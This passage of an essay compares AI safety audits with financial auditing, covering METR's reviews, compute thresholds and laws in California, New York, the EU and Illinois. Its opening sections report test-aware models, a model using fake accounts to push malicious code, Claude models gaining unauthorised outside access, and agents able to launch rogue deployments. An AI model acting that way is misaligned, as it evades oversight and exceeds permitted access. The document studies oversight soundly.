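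A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. For a random pair with one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for people.

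During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations predict the same good score, so the score can't be used to tell which is right. Similarly, KPMG's audit files looked better once the firm knew which ones the inspectors would read.

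Safeguard tests also have a statistical limit. If testers try 1,000 times to get a model's help with a weapon and never succeed, they can be 95 per cent confident that their success rate is below about 0.3 per cent, because at that rate they would have had only a 5 per cent chance of failing every time. But a 0.3 per cent success rate across 100,000 real attempts would still mean 300 successes. The calculation also assumes that attackers use the testers' methods, and a determined attacker will look for others.

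### Monitoring records and written arguments

Monitoring records show what models did outside a staged test, but the records may be incomplete. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered these in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth case from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as severe.

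Financial auditors know this problem well. It is easier to check that a recorded sale took place than that a company has recorded all its sales. Anthropic found the gap here while preparing material for an outsider, which is a good argument for involving outsiders.

Controls can also fail for a long time before anyone notices. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic retroactively changed its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk. If an accounting control had failed for eleven months, an auditor would estimate the largest dollar error it could have let through and compare that with the materiality threshold.

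Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a 186-page written safety argument. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, makes eight main claims. One is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have overlooked severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general. The evidence comes from earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause problems, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic concludes from each kind of evidence only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

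Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose two checks would each miss one misaligned model in ten. If they fail for unrelated reasons, together they will miss only about one in a hundred. But if both fail whenever a model recognises a test, together they may still miss one in ten. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. An auditor can check whether the evidence for each claim exists and supports it, but two auditors could reasonably disagree about how much the claims depend on one another. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, but this review is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

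### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions.

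The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited abilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

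A financial auditor in this position would have to decline to give an opinion. METR instead published its best guess along with its doubts. That is more useful to readers than no opinion, but an executive could hardly rely on it to certify that the company's controls are effective. METR's guess may also go out of date quickly, because it depends on what the models can't yet do.

METR had reached a similar result in May, when it reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about AI automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. That evidence included a small internal survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated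 any key field of research.

METR had far more access for two documents it published on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Even with the omitted evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

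Readers of a company's accounts can't see the auditor's working papers either. The PCAOB's inspectors can, and they judge the papers against written standards, but no comparable body inspects METR's work.

### The 10²⁶ threshold

Lawmakers also need a measurement to decide which models to regulate. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. The EU's AI Act uses a lower one, 10²⁵.

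On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders could not have reliably identified which models exceeded that threshold.

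Better algorithms are a large part of the reason. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ operations one year takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next. A fixed threshold therefore misses increasingly capable models, unless developers also use more computing power.

The result also depends on which operations one counts. California includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes. Its definition does not mention the operations that another model uses to write training material. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, while another model uses 2 × 10²⁵ to write practice problems. The total is 9 × 10²⁵ without the practice problems and 1.1 × 10²⁶ with them. If Kaplan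 counted less than California does, some of those Claude models could be above the legal threshold. When New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in 2025, it dealt with a related gap by also covering some models that learn from a larger frontier model's outputs.

A company becomes a frontier developer under California's law once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the threshold, so Anthropic would still be covered if it released only models below the threshold. But the law requires a company to publish a report with a new model only if that model is above the threshold.

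Earlier research focused mostly on the opposite problem, that too many models would exceed the thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI warned that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise such thresholds over time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using the number of operations only to pick out models for closer testing, and updating the threshold as the technology changed. California has partly followed this advice by requiring a state agency to recommend every year, beginning by January 2027, whether to update the definition.

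The federal government has chosen to measure models' abilities directly. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set out a policy of working with private companies on AI security. Under its voluntary scheme for developers, three federal bodies are to create a secret benchmark that the National Security Agency will use to decide which models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Developers may ask the agency how it is likely to classify a model.

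Keeping a benchmark secret makes it harder to train a model to get a particular score, but it also prevents outsiders from commenting on the benchmark or checking the results. A secret benchmark would therefore fail the SEC's requirement of due process.

### How much assurance could an audit give?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is.

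| Level | What the auditor relies on and can conclude | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and can speak mainly about a particular system | Yes; it matches the best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Has more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
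| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted, and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Can also rule out materially significant deception by the company | No |

METR's October review would probably rank no higher than AAL-1, because the reviewers had only Anthropic's own report. The November assessment was closer to AAL-2. Auditors at the higher levels would need secure access to training processes, governance records, staff and the inner workings of models, and some of the necessary techniques do not yet exist.

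AAL-4 is a higher level of assurance than financial auditors achieve. They give only reasonable assurance, and they missed the frauds at McKesson & Robbins and HealthSouth, so it would be unfair to reject AI audits because they can't rule out deception. But the definition of AAL-4 also depends on the word "materially", which AI auditors can't yet apply to anything as definite as the sums of money that financial auditors check.

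AI audits would also go out of date faster. A financial audit covers a year that has already ended, so a later sale can't make last year's revenue figure wrong. But a developer can change a model or its safeguards the day after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding automatically if they change. They would combine periodic reviews with continuous automated monitoring. An executive's quarterly certificate might need to state similar conditions.

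### Who would write the standards and check the auditors?

In July 2025 ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors. Schellman, the first firm that the American accreditation body ANAB approved for this work, had already certified Anthropic that January. The new standard should make certifiers more consistent, but it does not change what they check.

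Other proposals would create a body specifically for AI audits. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that simply publishing standards could do harm, because the standards would multiply, conflict and fall behind the technology. It proposes a permanent board to keep updating audit methods. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit, modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of the non-profit's standards.

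Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded standards body, and Google has put forward its own version. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training.

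An industry-funded body could probably pay experts more than a government agency could, and change its standards faster. But the law should require companies to fund it, as it does for the PCAOB. Otherwise, companies could block its reviews, as audit firms blocked those of the Public Oversight Board. A federal agency would have stronger legal powers, but it might be more open to political pressure, as Wheat's group feared in accounting.

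### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks developers of frontier models to set up four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
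2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees these teams and receives reports from them and from the auditors.

Public companies already use almost exactly this arrangement for their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But the accord does not provide a suitable published framework for deciding whether the controls are effective, which the SEC required in 2003. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended. The developer would therefore still decide what counts as working. The AI companies also agreed to meet regularly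 to establish standards, much as the large audit firms did in the 1930s.

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, though its text allows for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success for the president's approach (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but named no members. The executive order he signed the same day as the accord told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and did not address audits.

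The accord may still have had some effect. Sixteen days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cited it when announcing that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, responded that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If another team can't repeat a test, nobody can tell whether two auditors would reach the same conclusion.

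### Can evaluators be independent?

Critics object that AI evaluators depend on the companies they assess. METR was unusually frank about this dependence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

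The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and could not veto the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR decided which redactions were important enough to mention. It stood by its conclusions, but wrote that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some of its decisions, and that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

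Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR did its September evaluation without pay, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still needs Anthropic to give it access. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a different conflict because it is also Anthropic's partner in helping businesses adopt Claude. Sarbanes-Oxley bars financial auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

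People who propose rules have interests too. Several contributors to the assurance levels work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems and could benefit if audits became compulsory. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", where an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have been clearly better than no new law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

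Financial auditors have always taken fees from the companies they audit, and AI developers employ many of the people who understand the newest models, so excluding everyone with an interest would leave few qualified auditors. Accounting has rules to limit such conflicts of interest, so it does not rely on auditors' good character alone. Audit committees now choose the auditor, and the PCAOB inspects the work and can punish an audit firm that refuses to cooperate. Similar rules could help METR more than a larger budget would, because a company could no longer end an assessment by withdrawing. Congress has not passed such rules for AI, but Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of large developers.

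## What happened when AI laws required attestations or audits before standards existed?

Illinois, whose AI audits begin in 2028, followed other governments in asking for formal assurance about AI before anyone had agreed how to provide it. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required a senior executive to sign a statement of the company's compliance, but the governor vetoed it. New York City has enforced audits of hiring software since July 2023, but few of the employers that researchers checked had published one. The EU set August 2026 as the start date for most of its rules on high-risk AI, then postponed them.

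### California's certificate under penalty of perjury

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, came closer than any other American bill to requiring a Sarbanes-Oxley-style certificate for AI safety. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyses the April version of the bill, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and others likely to perform about as well.

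Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties or do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

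A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it had to protect the model from theft, follow a written safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Its chief technology officer or a more senior officer also had to sign a certificate every year stating that the developer was meeting these duties. By the summer, the penalty of perjury applied to this certificate too.

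Perjury in California means wilfully stating something one knows to be false, and is punishable by up to four years in prison. As under section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley, an honest mistake would not have been a crime. The April bill also treated a developer as compliant if it had made a safety determination in good faith, reported its error in time and stopped operating the model until it met the rules. This protection did not cover a developer that had relied on an unreasonable determination.

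But the bill did not set the standards an executive would certify against. Developers had to follow "covered guidance", which included guidance from NIST and the new Division, industry best practices, and standards from standard-setting organisations. The Division did not exist yet. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody knew which practices or organisations would count. It wanted the state to wait until the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, had finished its work.

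Wiener replied that he had deliberately left the definition open because the guidelines could not yet be fully specified. In its analysis, the committee sympathized with both sides. It called the language "arguably overly vague" and thought that developers needed clear direction and prosecutors needed concrete benchmarks.

Even the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, told the committee that the $500 million threshold would be extremely hard to assess in early tests. Suppose a model breaks into 12 of 40 simulated company networks. To estimate the damage in dollars, someone would have to assume which real systems attackers would choose, how many of them have the same flaws and how long repairs would take. An executive could know the test result and still not know whether the model crossed the threshold.

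The coalition also claimed that the bill trapped developers, because they could not test a model before training it and could not train it before declaring it safe. The committee pointed out that a developer only had to decide whether it could make the declaration, and expected that most could not. Most executives would then have signed the annual certificate, which mainly covered safeguards and procedures. But it also covered a duty not to release a model while an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, and no text defined how much risk was unreasonable.

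On 15 August 2024 Wiener amended the bill. Calvin explains the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The amendments removed the mention of perjury and replaced the certificates with "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the state's Attorney General. Only the existing law on giving false documents to public agencies would apply to these statements. Developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

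Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. In auditing, reasonable assurance means a high degree of confidence in a result, for example that the accounts contain no material error. Reasonable care means that someone acted as a reasonable person would have. An honest executive could more easily sign the amended statement, because an executive can find out what tests and safeguards the company used even when nobody can be sure what the model will do.

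The amendments also did more to supply the missing standards. They abolished the Frontier Model Division, which would only have issued guidance for auditors, and assigned an existing state agency to write binding rules instead. Auditors who knowingly misrepresented something material in a report could face civil penalties.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His veto message focused on the bill's scope. He thought it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener had removed the perjury penalty six weeks before the veto, so the veto is not evidence of whether Newsom would have accepted a certification backed by criminal penalties. Because the bill never took effect, nobody learned how executives would have behaved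 under such a certification. The case does suggest that the perjury penalty was hard to defend politically, since Wiener gave it up to answer the bill's critics even though it would have applied only to deliberate lies.

### What California and New York require instead

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill based on their report. California enacted that bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York enacted its RAISE Act in December, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

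Under SB 53, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. It must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

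The law forbids the company to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, but it doesn't require any executive to certify anything. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The same committee records that lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns.

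Unlike a certificate, a ban on false statements lets the company choose its own words. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the finance chief must sign a sentence that the SEC wrote and cannot weaken it. An AI developer in California must cover the required topics but can decide how much to claim about each. A statement that its safeguards "are designed to reduce" the risk of a biological attack would be true of almost any safeguards.

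The RAISE Act imposes similar publication duties, and Dunne (2026) describes it as combining incident reports with an oversight office. Developers in New York have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Lawmakers in California and New York considered mandatory audits but dropped them. California's would have started in 2030, more than four years after the law passed, so lack of time to prepare is unlikely to have been the only objection. In New York, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), lawmakers dropped the requirement during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

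### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City had already required audits of a different kind of AI. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool in advance. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

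The law was to apply from January 2023, but the city postponed enforcement twice, eventually to July, while it wrote the rules. The rules define the central measurement, called the "impact ratio". Suppose 1,000 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the software passes 400 of the men and 150 of the women on to an interview. The selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. Two auditors with the same data should get the same answer, a level of agreement that evaluators of a frontier model can't expect.

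The law sets no minimum ratio, however. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but an employer with a ratio of 0.75 complies with the city's law if it publishes the figure. Nobody licenses the auditors either. Employers largely decide whether the law applies to them, because the rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrides other conclusions. An employer can therefore say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several.

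In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had published an audit. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the rest. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law, does not use such software, or has decided that its software falls outside the law's definition.

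People who worked on the audits described the same weakness. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the city had not created an effective system of audits, partly because the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or what made an auditor independent. Auditors, software vendors and employers had to settle these points among themselves.

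The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools in about two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

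Missing standards can explain only part of this, because the required calculation was clear. Employers also had little incentive to publish the results. The fines were small, candidates seldom know that software has rejected them, and a bad ratio on an employer's own website could help a rejected applicant sue. The vague definition did the most damage where employers already had these reasons to stay silent, because it gave them a lawful-sounding reason to publish nothing. A law that covers a few named AI developers would avoid some of these problems, since a regulator would notice at once if one of five companies had published no audit.

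### The EU's postponed deadline

The EU's AI Act gave its technical standards a much larger role. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, a provider must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and sign a declaration that it does. In Sarbanes-Oxley terms, this is an attestation by the company. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

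The Act sets general requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the details to harmonised standards. Providers of some biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they apply those standards in full. If the standards do not exist, they must hire an outside body.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. The bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The first of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management, gained legal effect ten weeks later, on 14 October.

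In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make the start date depend on the standards, because standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. It argued that keeping the original date would raise companies' costs too much to be justified. Under the proposal, the Commission would decide when adequate standards or other guidance were available. The duties would start six months later for uses such as recruitment, and twelve months later for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. If the Commission never made that decision, the duties would start in December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

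The European Parliament and the member states accepted the delay but wanted dates that companies could plan around. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 therefore sets fixed start dates of December 2027 for recruitment and similar uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, the latest dates the Commission had proposed. The start dates no longer depend on the standards, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if some standards are still missing.

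EU lawmakers thus accepted the argument that companies should not have to attest to compliance before they have standards to follow. The delay hurts the people the rules were meant to protect. A job applicant in France, for example, will wait sixteen months longer for protection against a badly designed screening tool. It is also unclear whether the standards would have come sooner without a deadline, since the drafters missed the one they had.

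The EU handled general-purpose models differently. Developers' duties took effect on schedule in August 2025, less than a month after the Commission published its code of practice, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. Companies in 2002 had no such grace period, because their executives could be held liable for the first certificates they signed.

### Illinois orders an audit

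Illinois lawmakers announced an AI bill, SB 315, on 13 May 2026 (Capitol News Illinois, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, 2026). The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May, two weeks after the announcement (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of its duties from California but adds an annual audit. From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and show that it is competent, which includes having staff or contractors who are experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither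 side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the method and information the auditor used. The lead auditor signs to certify the results and so takes responsibility for them, whereas under section 302 the chief executive does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

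Only the state's Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking these duties, but the state's emergency management agency can impose smaller penalties over the registration details and fees that the Act also requires. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the maximum penalty in a suit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can incur these penalties by skipping the audit or, under the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed, by failing to comply with its own framework.

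### The objection that no such standards exist

In the first committee hearing, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. The sponsors then added the requirements on auditors' competence and the contents of the report, and postponed the audits from 2027 to 2028. The bill was stronger by the time Curran voted on it, and he later became one of its chief co-sponsors.

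Trade associations were not satisfied, and NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) makes their case most fully. It argues that nobody has developed generally accepted auditing standards for frontier model safety, that the bill assigns nobody to develop them, and that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or pay penalties. The Consumer Technology Association's *Letter to Senator Edly-Allen on SB 315* also objects that there are too few qualified auditors and no consensus on what standards they should follow.

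CCIA, another association of technology companies, asked the governor in its *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026) to copy Virginia and Connecticut and study the question first. Virginia has told a state agency to find out whether objective measurements of AI risk exist, what technical standards exist, and whether the state could license organisations to verify AI systems. These are sensible questions, and Illinois had not answered them when it passed its law.

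NetChoice weakened its case by attacking things that are not in the Act. It asked whether a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe would be an "unreasonable" risk, but the Act does not forbid developers from releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. It also criticised child-safety provisions as subjective, but those provisions are not in the Act. The Act leaves each developer to set out in its framework how much risk is acceptable, so an Illinois auditor will not have to decide that.

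Auditors of AI safety could already use some financial auditing standards. Of the ten that American auditors adopted in the 1940s, those on training, independence, care, planning, supervision and evidence could apply to almost any audit. For example, an auditor who accepted a developer's account of its safety tests without looking at the results would breach the standard on evidence. The standards on reporting are harder to transfer because they require the auditor to compare the accounts with GAAP, and AI safety has no equivalent.

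When the SEC imposed the same phrase on financial auditors in 1941, the profession had not adopted a text defining it, but thousands of auditors were doing similar work and could recognise a bad audit. A court interpreting the Illinois phrase in 2028 would find only a few organisations that had ever audited a frontier developer, and their methods differ.

### The supporters' answer

The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said lawmakers had looked into whether anyone could perform the audits. He described a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms and said large international accounting firms could also do them (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

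The NYU Stern Center also argues that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law itself will encourage people to develop methods and standards. It adds that the audit is modest, since the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own published framework, not whether its models are safe.

The first argument has some support from accounting. The PCAOB's standard for auditing internal control was approved only five months before the first year-ends it covered, and Illinois has allowed almost eighteen months. But Congress had required the PCAOB in 2002 to write that standard, while Illinois has not required anyone to write one. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act, could publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

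The second argument fits the Act's main purpose but not quite all of its wording, because the auditor must check compliance with every requirement of Section 10, which includes more than the duty to follow a framework.

| Duty in Section 10 | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework that covers ten listed topics | Compare the framework with the list |
| Comply with the framework | Compare the company's records with its promises, if the promises are precise |
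| Publish a report with each new model | Compare the report's date and contents with the Act |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Look at the summaries and when the company sent them |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Form a view of how dangerous the models are |

The last duty is the difficult one to audit, because it can require judging the model itself. If a developer has announced that its new model adds little to the risk of a biological attack, the auditor cannot tell whether that statement is false without judging the model. The Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an auditor could perhaps check only whether the developer had decent evidence. Two auditors might still disagree about that, as they might about METR's reviews of Anthropic.

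The second row depends on how developers word their frameworks. A company cannot break a promise such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which the NYU Stern Center quotes. If the framework promised that an outside laboratory would test every new model for at least ten working days before release, an auditor could check the dates. The threat of a fine encourages developers to choose the vaguer wording. An accounting firm might then have to decline the work, because attestation standards require suitable criteria and vague promises do not provide them.

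### Who could do the audits?

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), who want the law to succeed, write in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist". The Act creates no licence, register or disciplinary board for auditors. The large accounting firms know how to audit an organisation and can hire technical experts, but they would still have to build that expertise into an auditing method that meets the Act's terms. Specialist laboratories understand the models but do not usually attest to compliance. The writers founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they could profit if the profession develops.

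They consider this the normal order and compare Illinois with the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which they believe built a profession around the audit. The comparison is too favourable to Illinois, because the profession already existed and was licensed when Congress gave it more work in 1933. Their other example, Underwriters Laboratories, is a closer match. An insurance investigator founded it in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products, at a time when manufacturers vouched for their own goods and fires were destroying buildings.

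They may also read the independence rule too strictly when they suggest that many laboratories could not qualify because of their research with developers. The Act bars a financial interest, and an unpaid research relationship is arguably not one, so METR might be eligible. A laboratory could therefore audit a developer it depends on for access, even though that dependence might influence the laboratory.

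Another provision could make the audits hard to check afterwards. To protect trade secrets and security, it lets a developer make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict them from taking notes or keeping copies. If an auditor leaves with few notes, a reviewer who doubts the audit opinion will not have the kind of working papers that PCAOB inspectors rely on.

Some supporters worry less about the auditors than about whether stronger rules will follow. In a Capitol News Illinois article, Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania called the law's requirements modest for such a powerful technology and asked whether they would lead to stronger rules or become the long-term norm. The NYU Stern Center wants other states to go further and set standards for what the frameworks contain.

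The result is not yet known because no developer has had an audit under the Act, and the federal government could still intervene before 2028. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed the law although the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. Crowell & Moring add that in a December 2025 order, the president told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override state laws, though it is unclear whether the courts would allow this. The Act lets a developer comply with a federal rule instead if that rule requires a substantially equivalent audit.

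If the audits go ahead, outsiders will be able to compare them, because each published report must describe the audit method. If two auditors interpret "substantially complied" very differently, that should be visible by 2029. The state's emergency management agency must publish its first report on the Act, with any changes it recommends, by 1 January 2029. By then, it may have seen no more than one round of audits.

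## Can a duty to certify come before the standards?

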